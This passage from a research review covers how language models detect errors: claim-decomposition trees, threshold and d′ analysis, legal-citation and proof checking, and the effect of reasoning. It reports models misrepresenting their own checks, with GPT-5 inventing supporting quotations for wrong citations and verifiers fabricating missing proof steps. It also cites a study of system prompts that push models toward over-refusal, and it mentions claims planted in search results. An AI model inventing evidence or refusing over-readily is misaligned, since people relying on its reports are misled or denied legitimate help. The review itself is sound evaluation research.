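The tree did better than the chain with every verdict prompt, while reasoning step by step over the collected evidence made no real difference. The tree's gain came mostly from reaching a verdict on more claims. With the direct verdict prompt, the published scores imply that the chain judged about 215 claims correctly and the tree about 243. Among claims that received a verdict, the chain was right about 85% of the time and the tree about 87%.

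One claim was that a US pandemic aid programme gave businesses an average of about $11,000 per employee. The chain found a maximum payment per person, while one of the tree's questions was about the total spending and the number of employees covered, which gave an average of about $10,020. A better question can help, but the tree's three questions per step also require three times as many searches. The tree's lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04 when the verification stage gave both methods another round of searching. A chain with three searches per step would be a fairer comparison. The study also ran each method only once, and the same search query sometimes returned different results.

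In *Iterative Tree Analysis for Medical Critics*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system that extracts claims from a medical text and searches for evidence on each one. If the evidence settles a claim, the system stops there. Otherwise it splits the claim into smaller ones, such as statements about the organs or molecules involved, and searches again. It then works back up from the smallest claims, labelling each parent claim as accepted, rejected or unsubstantiated.

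The tree method averaged 86.9% accuracy across six medical topics on texts in which a language model had falsified some claims. LongFact, which searches repeatedly but builds no tree, averaged 75.8%. The gap was smaller on unaltered texts, where the tree method scored 93.4% and LongFact 90.3%.

The method's accuracy may come from how it extracts claims rather than from the tree. Huang and colleagues kept the tree and changed only the extraction step. Splitting the text into minimal facts gave an F1 of 73.2%. Adding enough context for each fact to make sense alone raised it to 81.4%, and prompts written for medical text raised it to 87.8%. An extractor trained for the task reached 88.6%. No test removed the tree and kept the extractor, so the results can't show how much the tree contributed.

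### Retrieval or structure?

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test by holding the evidence constant. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, they gave Qwen3-14B rumours from Twitter along with news articles they had already collected. People had divided the evidence among the parts of each rumour and labelled each part as true, false or unverified.

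| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole claim, all evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Splitting a claim clearly helped only when each part came with both its own evidence and a correct label. A real detector has to find the evidence and produce the labels itself. On MMM-Fact, a set of claims from many fields, the model was given unlabeled parts with the same evidence repeated for each, and F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688.

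Splitting claims also brought little or no benefit in other tests without extra searching. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which checks claims against a supplied document, splitting each claim into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's performance and made checking cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B checked claims about numbers, and a trained judge chose the best of ten chains of thought. Adding sub-questions lowered F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%, partly because some of them led the model into side issues.

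However, *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced that set of numerical claims, reports that decomposition improved its own fact-checking system by 31.6%. The benefit evidently depends on the rest of the system. Decomposition looks most promising when it helps the system search for a specific missing fact, as in the aid-programme example, and least promising when the detector already has all the evidence.

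### Where these methods break

Bad splits cause some of the errors. *QuanTemp* describes wrong verdicts that occurred because claims were split too finely or not enough. Serious mistakes may be uncommon with a good prompt, though. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers about animal health, had problems in 11 of the 120 splits its developers examined. Correcting those 11 changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006.

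Judging the parts of a claim can be harder than producing them. Akhter and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B labelled part of a rumour false, it was right only 28% of the time. Since one false part makes the whole claim false, these false alarms can spread up the tree. Vague claims can also cause errors. One belief tree started from the claim that Linux has limited adoption compared with Windows and macOS. The model wrote two reasonable premises about how widely people use Linux, and the tree treated them as contradicting the claim, though the claim may have been only about personal computers.

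A more basic problem arises when all the branches share an error. If the model has learned the same error that the claim contains and repeats it when asked, the resulting correction will be identical to the claim. In the earlier example, this would raise the probability of the false claim from 67% to 89%.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and picked out the consistent errors, where all 15 were wrong in the same way. A detector based on disagreement between samples scored an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on others. Among Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer of the other errors but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

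A second model may help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding another model, but they read its internal activations instead of prompting it. Searching the web can also reveal the error, unless the web pages repeat it. In *ToE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a tree for claims that attackers have planted in search results. It searches for counter-evidence and weighs the credibility of each source. They report gains of 4 to 24 percentage points over other methods, and the gains were especially large on the planted claims.

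Checking long documents with trees can take a lot of computation. For a report with 300 claims, belief trees of the size described above would take about 12,000 model responses. The web-searching tree could run up to 18 searches per claim, or 5,400 in all. Even the smallest argument tree needs five responses per claim: two arguments, two ratings and a comparison. ToE reduces the work by splitting only claims with weak evidence. A detector without web access could similarly build trees only for claims in which the model has low confidence, but it would then skip errors that the model repeats with high confidence.

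Checking each claim in a separate tree can also miss contradictions within the document. If a report gives one growth rate in its opening and another in a later table, each may look plausible on its own. Unless a search finds the true figure, the detector has to compare the two passages, and a single prompt containing the whole report can do that with less computation than hundreds of trees.

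## When a prompt makes the model more suspicious and when it makes it more accurate

Some of the prompts described so far, such as the tree-of-thought prompt given to GPT-4o for smart contracts, raised recall only by lowering the model's threshold for reporting an error. Others made the model better at telling errors from non-errors. Recall alone doesn't show which happened.

*trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of detectors that check the work of AI agents, contains an extreme example. One detector received only the outcome of each run, and for four types of inserted error this text was identical to that of the error-free version. The detector had no way to identify these errors, yet its recall ranged from 34% to 76% across the four types. A second detector, which used the same model but received every step, flagged all 200 of these errors and none of the 100 error-free runs.

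### Telling the two apart

To tell a lower threshold from better discrimination, one has to run the old and the new prompt on the same items, including correct ones. If recall rises and the false positive rate falls, discrimination has improved, and no calculation is needed. If both rise, one can work out how much recall a lower threshold would have added on its own. Keep d′ at its value for the old prompt, insert the new prompt's false positive rate, and solve for recall:

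z(expected recall) = d′(old prompt) + z(F of new prompt).

Suppose the old prompt has a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%, so that d′ is 1.28. If the new prompt raises the false positive rate to 20%, a lower threshold alone would raise recall to 67%. A recall of 80% would mean that the new prompt also improved discrimination, and a recall of 60% would mean that it made discrimination worse.

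### Citations to the wrong page

Lawyers support legal claims by citing earlier court decisions, often with the number of the page that is supposed to contain the support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether models notice when the cited text does not support the claim. The test inserts errors into citations from real court opinions and legal briefs, at three levels of difficulty:

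- Easy: a citation to an unrelated case replaces the original.
- Medium: the replacement is another case cited in the same document (court opinions only).
- Hard: the case stays the same and only the page number changes.

The detector receives the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the whole decision if the citation gives no page. Verma tested 14 configurations of 13 models, with one model run at two reasoning settings. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones. For wrong-page citations, recall was only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

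Many of the misses included invented evidence. In one example, an opinion quotes a sentence saying that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cites page 371 of a decision about Donald Trump's casinos. The correct page is 364, and page 371 is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it with a quotation that is not on the page. In roughly two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it does not. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to doubt the citation.

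In 92% of the misses that involved a direct quotation from the cited decision, the quoted words were not on the page. An ordinary text search could catch many of these, but it would need to allow for omissions and bracketed changes in legitimate quotations.

Verma then added instructions to address these failures. The model had to check that any quoted words appear in the supplied text and that the text supports the specific claim, rather than just covering the same topic. The new prompt also warned against claiming that a page "expressly states" something that isn't there, and included an example of a wrong page from the right case.

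The table shows GPT-5.4's results on court opinions. The last column assumes that 50 of every 1,000 citations are wrong and that all 50 cite the wrong page.

| GPT-5.4 | Recall, wrong pages | False positive rate | d′ | c | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% | 0.97 | 0.52 | 14% |
| High reasoning effort | 59.8% | 13.1% | 1.37 | 0.44 | 19% |
| Instruction to check the page | 66.3% | 22.6% | 1.17 | 0.17 | 13% |
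| Both | 73.2% | 19.5% | 1.48 | 0.12 | 16% |

Reasoning raised recall and lowered the false positive rate, so it improved discrimination. This is also a fairly clean test of written reasoning, because the original prompt describes steps of legal analysis but its answer format puts the verdict before the explanation. Without the reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 could not write out those steps before giving its verdict.

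The instruction raised recall by 18 points, more than reasoning did, but mostly by lowering the threshold for flagging an error. With no change in discrimination, the higher false positive rate would have come with a recall of about 59%, a gain of 10 points. The other 8 points came from better discrimination. On recall alone, the instruction looks better than reasoning, even though it makes each flag slightly less likely to be right.

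The instruction worked much better on briefs. It raised GPT-5.4's recall from 64% to 91% and its false positive rate from 15% to 24%, so d′ rose from 1.41 to 2.04. Reasoning alone brought d′ to 1.98, and using both gave no further improvement. These figures are less certain because the briefs contain at most 145 citations with page numbers.

Any d′ calculated from this study is questionable, because the false positive rate seems to cover all valid citations, most of which have no page number, while recall on hard errors covers only citations that have one. If the instruction causes more false alarms on citations with page numbers, as seems likely, these figures make the instruction look better than it is. The comparison between reasoning and no reasoning should be less affected.

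### Skeptical or selective?

Verma concludes that the instruction made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". The published rates for court opinions only partly support this. All 14 configurations became more skeptical, with c falling by a median of 0.36. But most also became slightly more selective, as d′ rose for 12 of the 14, by up to 0.28. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

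| Court opinions, without → with the instruction | Recall, wrong pages | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% → 57.6% | 12.8% → 18.8% | 1.08 → 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 |

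Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate tripled. If only its threshold had fallen, its recall should have reached 86%, but it reached 78%. Its discrimination may still not have got worse, because the 86% figure assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong items as among correct ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found unequal variation in three models answering factual questions, with the spread for one kind of item 0.52 to 0.84 times the spread for the other. If a similar ratio of about 0.64 applied to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a change of threshold would explain its entire fall in d′.

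The models also rank differently by d′ than by recall. With the original prompt, GPT-4o had the highest recall on wrong pages in court opinions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest because it seldom flagged anything. Yet Opus's d′ was about twice GPT-4o's, and with the instruction it was the highest of all the models.

### Thresholds that move by accident

The threshold can also shift when a detector is given another model's reasoning along with its answer, even if nobody has asked the detector to be stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly verified them. Recall stayed between 99% and 100%, but the more detailed accounts made some models reject correct recommendations. The false positive rate rose from 58% to 96% in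 the most susceptible model and barely changed in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and labelling the reviews reduced the false positives considerably.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found the opposite shift. They had three open models check solutions to math problems, sometimes after an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, the checking and repair exchange lowered the false positive rate by 3 to 12 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. They detected no gain in d′. On a test with only correct solutions, the change would have looked like an increase in accuracy.

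A lower false positive rate can still be an improvement. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of the false alarms by hand and found that 82% were wrong rather than disputable, so these models were probably too strict to begin with.

The newest evidence on prompts and thresholds comes from a related task, deciding whether to refuse a request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated unsafe requests as the items to flag and compared eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The prompts had smaller effects on how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones, and these effects differed between models. More explicit prompts also increased refusals without reliably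 improving this ability. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but each of these answered only about 30 requests per prompt, so the evidence is stronger for the ten open models. Refusing a request also differs from finding an error, because a model may recognize that a request is unsafe and comply anyway.

### ReaLMistake and the reluctant models of 2024

In early 2024, some of the strongest models flagged far too few errors. Kamoi and colleagues tested 12 models on *ReaLMistake*, a set of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, about 650 of which contain natural errors. The responses come from three tasks: writing a math problem that meets a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question can be answered. Each tested model had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict.

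The table covers GPT-4's responses to the claim-checking task, 63% of which were faulty. The last two columns are calculated from precision, recall and that share.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 83% | 62% | 70% | 85% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 39% | 78% | 49% | 18% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 12% | 95% | 21% | 1% | 1.1 |

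Llama 2 70B has the highest F1 of the three models and GPT-4 the lowest. But Llama flagged correct responses about as often as faulty ones, so its verdicts were useless for finding errors. GPT-4 could distinguish faulty responses from correct ones to some extent, but it rarely flagged any. Its d′ is a rough estimate because it rests on about two false alarms across four versions of the prompt. If it is roughly right, a neutral threshold would have given GPT-4 a recall of about 71% and a false positive rate of about 29%. Human experts found 95.5% of the errors in a sample from this task, with equally high precision.

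GPT-4 therefore needed a lower threshold, but small changes to the prompt barely affected its recall or that of Claude 3 Opus. Averaged over all 12 models, swapping the order of the two possible verdicts changed recall by 16 points with one wording and 27 with another, and changing the wording changed it by 17. It is unclear which order raises recall, because the paper's main text says that putting "error" first does, while the appendix and the printed prompts suggest that putting "no error" first does. *Represented but misread* (2026), a later study of whether models can recognize AI-written text, deliberately changed the order of the answers to shift the threshold without affecting discrimination.

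Kamoi and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving a model's answers:

- **Self-consistency.** With five samples per response, GPT-4's recall rose from 13% to 16% on claim-checking and fell from 14% to 11% on answerable questions. It rose from 66% to 76% on math problems, but each test had only 50 responses.
- **A majority vote of three open models.** Its F1 was below that of the best single model on all three tasks.
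- **Written evaluation steps.** These changed GPT-4's F1 by between −7 and +6 points, with no consistent direction.

The failure of voting is not surprising, since voting tends to drop errors that a model notices only occasionally.

Some later models flag errors more readily. GPT-4o flagged 35% of valid citations in Verma's test, and He and colleagues found that it reported many more errors in financial documents than other models did, with high recall and low precision. GPT-5 also flagged clinical notes readily. Claude Opus 4.6 flags more sparingly, closer to the GPT-4 of 2024. Predicting whether a strong model will flag too little or too much now requires testing it on the documents in question.

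Accuracy has also improved on some tasks, as von Recum and colleagues found on *BIG-Bench Mistake*. In the study of mathematical proofs described next, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort missed only 5% of the flawed proofs in one set.

### Pooling strict and lenient prompts

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked models to judge proofs that other models had written for competition problems and that human experts had graded. One existing prompt, which tells the model to check every step strictly, cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many correct ones.

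The smaller open models had the opposite weakness, accepting more flawed proofs than the larger models while rejecting about as many correct ones. Sometimes a model repeated a proof's faulty argument and approved it. Other times it made up the missing justification, much as GPT-5 made up support for legal citations.

Naik and colleagues used Claude Code, a programming agent, to search for prompts that would help the open model GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, which differ in how strict they are and what they look for:

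- **Extreme Skeptic** tells the model to assume that the proof is wrong unless it is convinced of every step. It found 108 of the 140 errors, but it also has a high rate of false alarms.
- **False Lemma Verifier** tells the model to look for counterexamples to the intermediate results that a proof states. It raises few false alarms and misses many errors.
- **Proof Repair** asks what would have to change to make the proof correct, and rejects the proof if anything would. This puts the model's habit of filling gaps to use.

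For 137 of the 140 proofs, at least one of the 12 prompts led the model to the right error. But on a larger set, the model wrongly rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, depending on the prompt. Rejecting a proof whenever the model reports an error under any prompt would make this rate much higher, because the false alarms from all 12 prompts would add up.

The team therefore ran a second search, this time for the set of prompts and voting rule with the highest balanced accuracy. The resulting method runs one general prompt five times and seven specialized prompts once each, for a total of 12 calls to the model. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are "correct", so five objections are enough to reject it.

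A simplified calculation shows why such a rule can separate flawed proofs from correct ones better than a single call does. Suppose each of the 12 calls independently rejects 60% of flawed proofs and 25% of correct ones. A rule that requires at least five rejections would then flag 94% of flawed proofs but only 16% of correct ones. Both rates improve because 60% is well above the required share of votes (5 in 12, or 42%) and 25% is well below it. The rule can also catch errors that most calls miss. If each call detects an error 40% of the time, the rule catches it 56% of the time, while a rule that required seven rejections would catch it only 16% of the time.

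Real calls to the same model aren't independent, so the actual gain is smaller, though still considerable. With the pool, GPT-OSS-120B missed 14% of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 14% of correct ones, for a d′ of about 2.2. Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on another set rose from 75.5% to 85.2%, although the team had tuned the pool only on GPT-OSS-120B.

The variety of the prompts seems to matter. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the pool of different prompts, even when the team picked the best voting rule afterwards. Repeated calls with one prompt tend to produce the same mistakes, which voting cannot remove, while prompts that target different things produce more varied mistakes. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt brought almost no benefit. For a company report, this suggests checking the arithmetic, the sources and the internal consistency in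 separate calls instead of listing all three in one prompt.

Smaller models also had more to gain because their verdicts were less stable. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row for only 77% of the proofs in that second set, and pooling raised this to 92%. Naik and colleagues ran the pool only on open models, so it's unclear how much it would help the more consistent frontier models.

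### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, such as the ten minutes a lawyer spends checking a valid citation, and let M be the cost of a missed error. If P is the probability that an item is wrong, flagging it is worthwhile when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × A, which means when

P > A / (A + M).

If a wrong citation in a court filing does as much harm as five hours of lost work, M is 30 times A. The lawyer should then check any citation with more than about a 3% chance of being wrong.

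Most prompts return a verdict and no probability, so the practical choice is usually between detectors. For any two of them, one can calculate how many extra false alarms each additional error caught would cost:

(1 − p) × (increase in F) / (p × (increase in H)),

where p is again the share of items that are wrong. This needs no assumptions about bell curves. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, adding the instruction to check the page raises F by 6.4 points and H by 13.4. If 5% of citations are wrong, each additional error costs about nine false alarms. Similar comparisons among the four versions of GPT-5.4 give the following choices.

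| Cost of a missed error, in false alarms | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | No checking |
| 4 to 9 | Reasoning |
| 9 to 57 | Reasoning and the instruction |
| More than 57 | Check every citation by hand |

GPT-5.4 without reasoning is never the best choice, with or without the instruction, unless the cost of running the model matters. The table assumes that all the errors are wrong pages and that the lawyer recognizes a real error once the model flags it. If 20% of citations were wrong, the limits would be almost five times lower.

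Rewriting a prompt is a clumsy way to adjust the threshold, because the false positive rate can rise by 1 point in one model and 25 in another, as it did with Verma's instruction. A pool of prompts offers more control, since one can change the number of objections it needs. Another option is to have the detector give each item a score and flag those above a chosen limit. If p, the two costs and d′ are known, the best position for the limit under the signal detection model is

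c = ln[(1 − p)A / (pM)] / d′.

For the lawyer, a missed error is 30 times as bad as a false alarm (M = 30A), and 5% of citations are wrong. With a d′ of 1.48, the best threshold c is about −0.3. GPT-5.4 with reasoning and the instruction has a c of 0.12, so it still flags too few citations. But moving it to the best threshold would reduce the total harm from misses and false alarms by only about 8%, so the threshold needn't be exact.

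Written reasoning can make a model's scores less useful when false alarms have to be very rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) took the score from the probabilities that a model gives to the two possible verdicts, which worked much better than asking it to state its confidence. Reasoning usually made the models more accurate overall, but it also pushed nearly all the scores toward 0 or 1, including those of wrong verdicts, so it was hard to find a threshold that excluded the false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, a version of Llama 3 8B trained to recognize unsafe text caught 40% of it without reasoning and only 14% with reasoning. Averaged over six tests of hallucination detection, reasoning models of the same size caught 83% of hallucinations with their default threshold and 35% with a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives. Combining the scores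 obtained with and without reasoning recovered much of the loss. The models were small or medium-sized, with at most 70 billion parameters.

A limit chosen on test data may also fail on real documents. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a prompt that scores clinical notes for omissions and flags any note scoring below 10. At least 90% of the error-free test notes scored exactly 10, but the same limit flagged 44% of real notes in which reviewers had found no errors. Lowering the limit reduced the false positive rate to about 5%, and the detector then caught 25% to 32% of real errors. The false positive rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three products that had written the notes, so each product needed its own limit, chosen using notes from that product that people had already checked.

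## Models trained to reason, and which errors and documents gain

Chain-of-thought prompts make a model reason when it would otherwise answer straight away. A reasoning model reasons without such a prompt. Its developers train it on problems whose answers they can check, and reward the reasoning that leads to right answers. Over many rounds, the model learns to use helpful steps more often, such as rechecking a result or dropping an approach that isn't working. A model without this training mostly imitates the written reasoning in the text it learned from.

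Some reasoning models let the user switch the reasoning off. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is the cleanest test of how written reasoning affects a detector, because the prompt and documents also stay the same. Swapping a direct prompt for a chain-of-thought prompt also changes the wording, which by itself changed recall by 17 points on ReaLMistake. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model changes almost everything. Switching the reasoning off could still exaggerate the gain, because a model that learned to rely on long reasoning may do worse without it than a model trained to answer directly.

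### Telling a reasoning model to reason

Telling a model to think step by step adds little if it already does so. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested eight models on 198 PhD-level science questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt. The instruction raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made answers take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds.

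The five models without built-in reasoning gained more on average, up to 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but several became less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17 points, so the instruction seems to have caused occasional mistakes on questions the model otherwise answered reliably. Many of these models also wrote out some reasoning without being told to, so a direct prompt has to rule out reasoning explicitly or restrict the output format.

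These were multiple-choice questions, not documents to check. The extra time should also apply to error detection, but the accuracy figures may not, because a multiple-choice test has no equivalent of a false alarm.

### Financial documents with reasoning on and off

He and colleagues ran the most informative comparison on their Chinese financial documents, a collection they call FinED-Bench. It has 973 documents with 4,123 inserted errors of 15 types, in three classes:

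- **General knowledge errors**, which a reader without financial training could spot, such as the date April 31 or a missing figure.
- **Financial knowledge errors**, such as a company that raises equity "through debt financing", or a reference to the wrong law.
- **Financial reasoning errors**, such as a total that doesn't add up, or a tax rate of 6% in one place and 8% in another.

The table gives results for two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, with reasoning off and on. The first number in each cell is the result with reasoning off.

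| Error class | 8B precision | 8B recall | 8B F1 | 14B precision | 14B recall | 14B F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 30% → 54% | 22% → 42% | 25% → 48% | 31% → 53% | 37% → 50% | 34% → 51% |
| Financial knowledge | 15% → 51% | 23% → 31% | 18% → 39% | 24% → 54% | 30% → 33% | 27% → 41% |
| Financial reasoning | 7% → 37% | 11% → 22% | 9% → 28% | 16% → 41% | 17% → 23% | 17% → 29% |
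| All errors | 16% → 49% | 19% → 34% | 17.4% → 40.0% | 25% → 51% | 29% → 38% | 27.2% → 43.2% |

Reasoning improved every score. For the 14B model, precision rose much more than recall. The published rates imply that with reasoning it found about 1,550 errors instead of 1,210, and raised about 1,500 false alarms instead of 3,600. By contrast, chain-of-thought prompts mostly added false alarms when GPT-4 was tested on *BIG-Bench Mistake*.

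One likely reason is the output format, a list that gives each error's type, then the faulty text, then an explanation. With reasoning off, the model reports each error before explaining it. Reasoning lets it check a suspected error, and drop it if necessary, before starting the list. Some of the gain may also come from better labelling, since a flag with the wrong error type counts as a false alarm.

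The prompt defined all 15 error types and gave examples, whether reasoning was on or off. Reasoning still made a large difference, even though the model had these instructions in both cases. This helps answer a question the RadCoT study left open, whether a checklist does more than tell the model what to look for.

He and colleagues also tried eight ways of setting up the task, and reasoning raised F1 for both models in all of them. The setups varied in whether the model read the whole document or one piece at a time, whether it looked for all error types or one at a time, and whether it saw examples.

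In the same experiment, when Qwen3-14B read whole documents with examples and looked for one error type at a time, recall rose from 40% to 50%, but precision fell from 46% to 21% and F1 from 43% to 29%. To remove false alarms, separate checks therefore need a vote, as in the pool of prompts for mathematical proofs, or a second look at each flag.

### Why reasoning is not enough by itself

GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning, scored higher than either Qwen3 model, with an F1 of 48.3%. Its recall was 67% and its precision only 38%, a different balance from that of the Qwen3 models. One false alarm was the phrase "first-quarter report for 2025", which it flagged because it took 2025 to be an impossible date. GPT-4o also wrote the errors used in the test, and some of its recall figures don't fit the number of errors in the full collection, so the team may have scored it on fewer documents.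 Even so, a stronger model that answers directly can rival a weaker one that reasons.

Training a model on reasoning doesn't guarantee that it detects errors well either. DeepSeek distilled its larger model, DeepSeek-R1, into Qwen3-8B by training Qwen3-8B further on reasoning that R1 had written. The distilled version had the same precision as the ordinary Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, about 50%, but less than half the recall, and its F1 was 23.3%. Fin-R1, a model trained to reason about finance, had an F1 of 3.2%, below the 9.9% of the model its developers started from.

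Training on the task itself did help. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 18,000 passages, roughly half of them free of errors, and included reasoning for the faulty ones. The model's F1 rose from 43.2% to 53.9%. They created the training and test errors with the same process, so part of this improvement may not carry over to natural errors.

Two second-year finance students who checked 100 of the documents reached an F1 of 63.6%. Their precision was about 84%, but they found only 44% of the reasoning errors. A detector that catches errors people miss could therefore be useful even if its F1 is lower than theirs.

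On a small English set of 56 documents, reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's precision from 17% to 47% but its recall only from 38% to 42%. GPT-5 did best on this set but still missed half the errors. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026 with reasoning switched off. The newest model tested both with and without reasoning is GPT-5.4. Reasoning also raised its recall and lowered its false positive rate on legal citations, though by less.

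### Errors that need a calculation or a comparison

Reasoning produced the largest gain in F1 points on general knowledge errors, the simplest class. The 14B model's F1 rose by 18 points on these and by 12 on reasoning errors. The largest proportional gain was on reasoning errors, where the 8B model's F1 more than tripled. The gain in points matters more to someone who wants to find errors. Some of the 15 error types remain difficult to detect.

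| Error type, Qwen3-14B | F1, reasoning off | F1, reasoning on | Recall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible date | 53% | 71% | 71% |
| Wrong unit | 46% | 69% | 62% |
| Contradictory dates | 28% | 46% | 33% |
| Contradictory statements | 19% | 29% | 21% |
| Inconsistent figures | 13% | 20% | 23% |
| Wrong calculation | 0% | 19% | 13% |

With reasoning off, the model found almost no calculation errors, as expected if it must do the sum before writing anything. With reasoning on, it still missed 87% of them, though the arithmetic is simple. In one example, a document gives annual demand as 285,995 hip joint systems, then lists demand for three kinds as 102,264, 173,303 and 1,042. These add up to 276,609 because the last figure is missing a digit. But nothing in the sentence indicates that the numbers should be added, and a financial report contains dozens of sums that someone could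 check. Reasoning helps once the model starts a check, but the model first has to choose which one to do.

A prompt can specify that choice. While building the test, He and colleagues prompted a model to write every numerical relationship in a passage as a formula, such as one value minus another equals a third. A detector could do the same and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. They didn't test this method for finding errors, but it would address both weaknesses.

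### Evidence at hand

A detector given both a claim and a source has the information it needs to judge whether the source supports the claim. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) studied this task with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model small enough to run on a phone. They trained two versions on the same 24,100 examples. One learned to write a short line of reasoning in the style of GPT-4o-mini before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. They tested both on about 29,300 claims from nine collections.

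| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, direct prompt | 55.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B, chain-of-thought prompt | 51.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained to give a verdict | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained to reason and then give a verdict | 78.1% |
| AlignScore, 355 million parameters, no written reasoning | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters, no written reasoning | 77.4% |

Prompting this model to reason made its verdicts worse, but training it to reason made them much better. A model with 1 billion parameters probably can't produce useful reasoning without training on many examples of it.

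The 20.6-point gap between the two trained versions probably overstates what reasoning adds. AlignScore and MiniCheck write no reasoning, yet both did far better than the version trained to give only a verdict, even though AlignScore is about a third of its size. Something other than the lack of reasoning must therefore have lowered that version's score. The same version scored 21.7% on a second test, which used scientific claims. That is much worse than guessing and suggests a technical fault, such as answers in the wrong format. The safer conclusion is that training it to reason brought a very small model up to the level of a specialized one seven times its size.

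The model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. With very short reasoning, it tended to miss errors because it accepted claims that merely repeated words from the source. It tended to reject claims that the source did support when its reasoning was very long. Rao and colleagues point out that the length may not be the cause, since harder claims lead to longer reasoning.

Having the evidence doesn't help if the model can't work out the answer from it. In another test, the source was a school math problem and the claim gave a right or wrong answer to it. The model trained to reason was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding about 1,000 scientific and math examples to its training raised this to 61.0%.

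### Facts the model already knows

When the detector has no source, it must rely on what it learned in training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, published in November 2026, tests this case with short passages in Chinese and English, based on encyclopedia entries and quiz questions. About half contain inserted errors, such as a wrong date or institution. The detector can also answer "uncertain", which earns half a point.

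The study switched reasoning on and off in five Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, they located the wrong words more accurately and corrected more of them. One passage described a Samsung television service as running on the webOS operating system. In its reasoning, the model wrote that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and it then reported the error. In another case, reasoning prevented a false alarm about a film's director. Written steps can therefore bring up a fact that the model has learned but would otherwise not have used.

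A second set of passages describes people, places and events that don't exist. Reasoning made the models flag more of these passages and answer "uncertain" less often. This is weak evidence of better detection, because every passage in the set is invented. "Uncertain" may be the better answer for a passage about an unknown person. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the first set, answered "uncertain" for 93% of the invented English passages.

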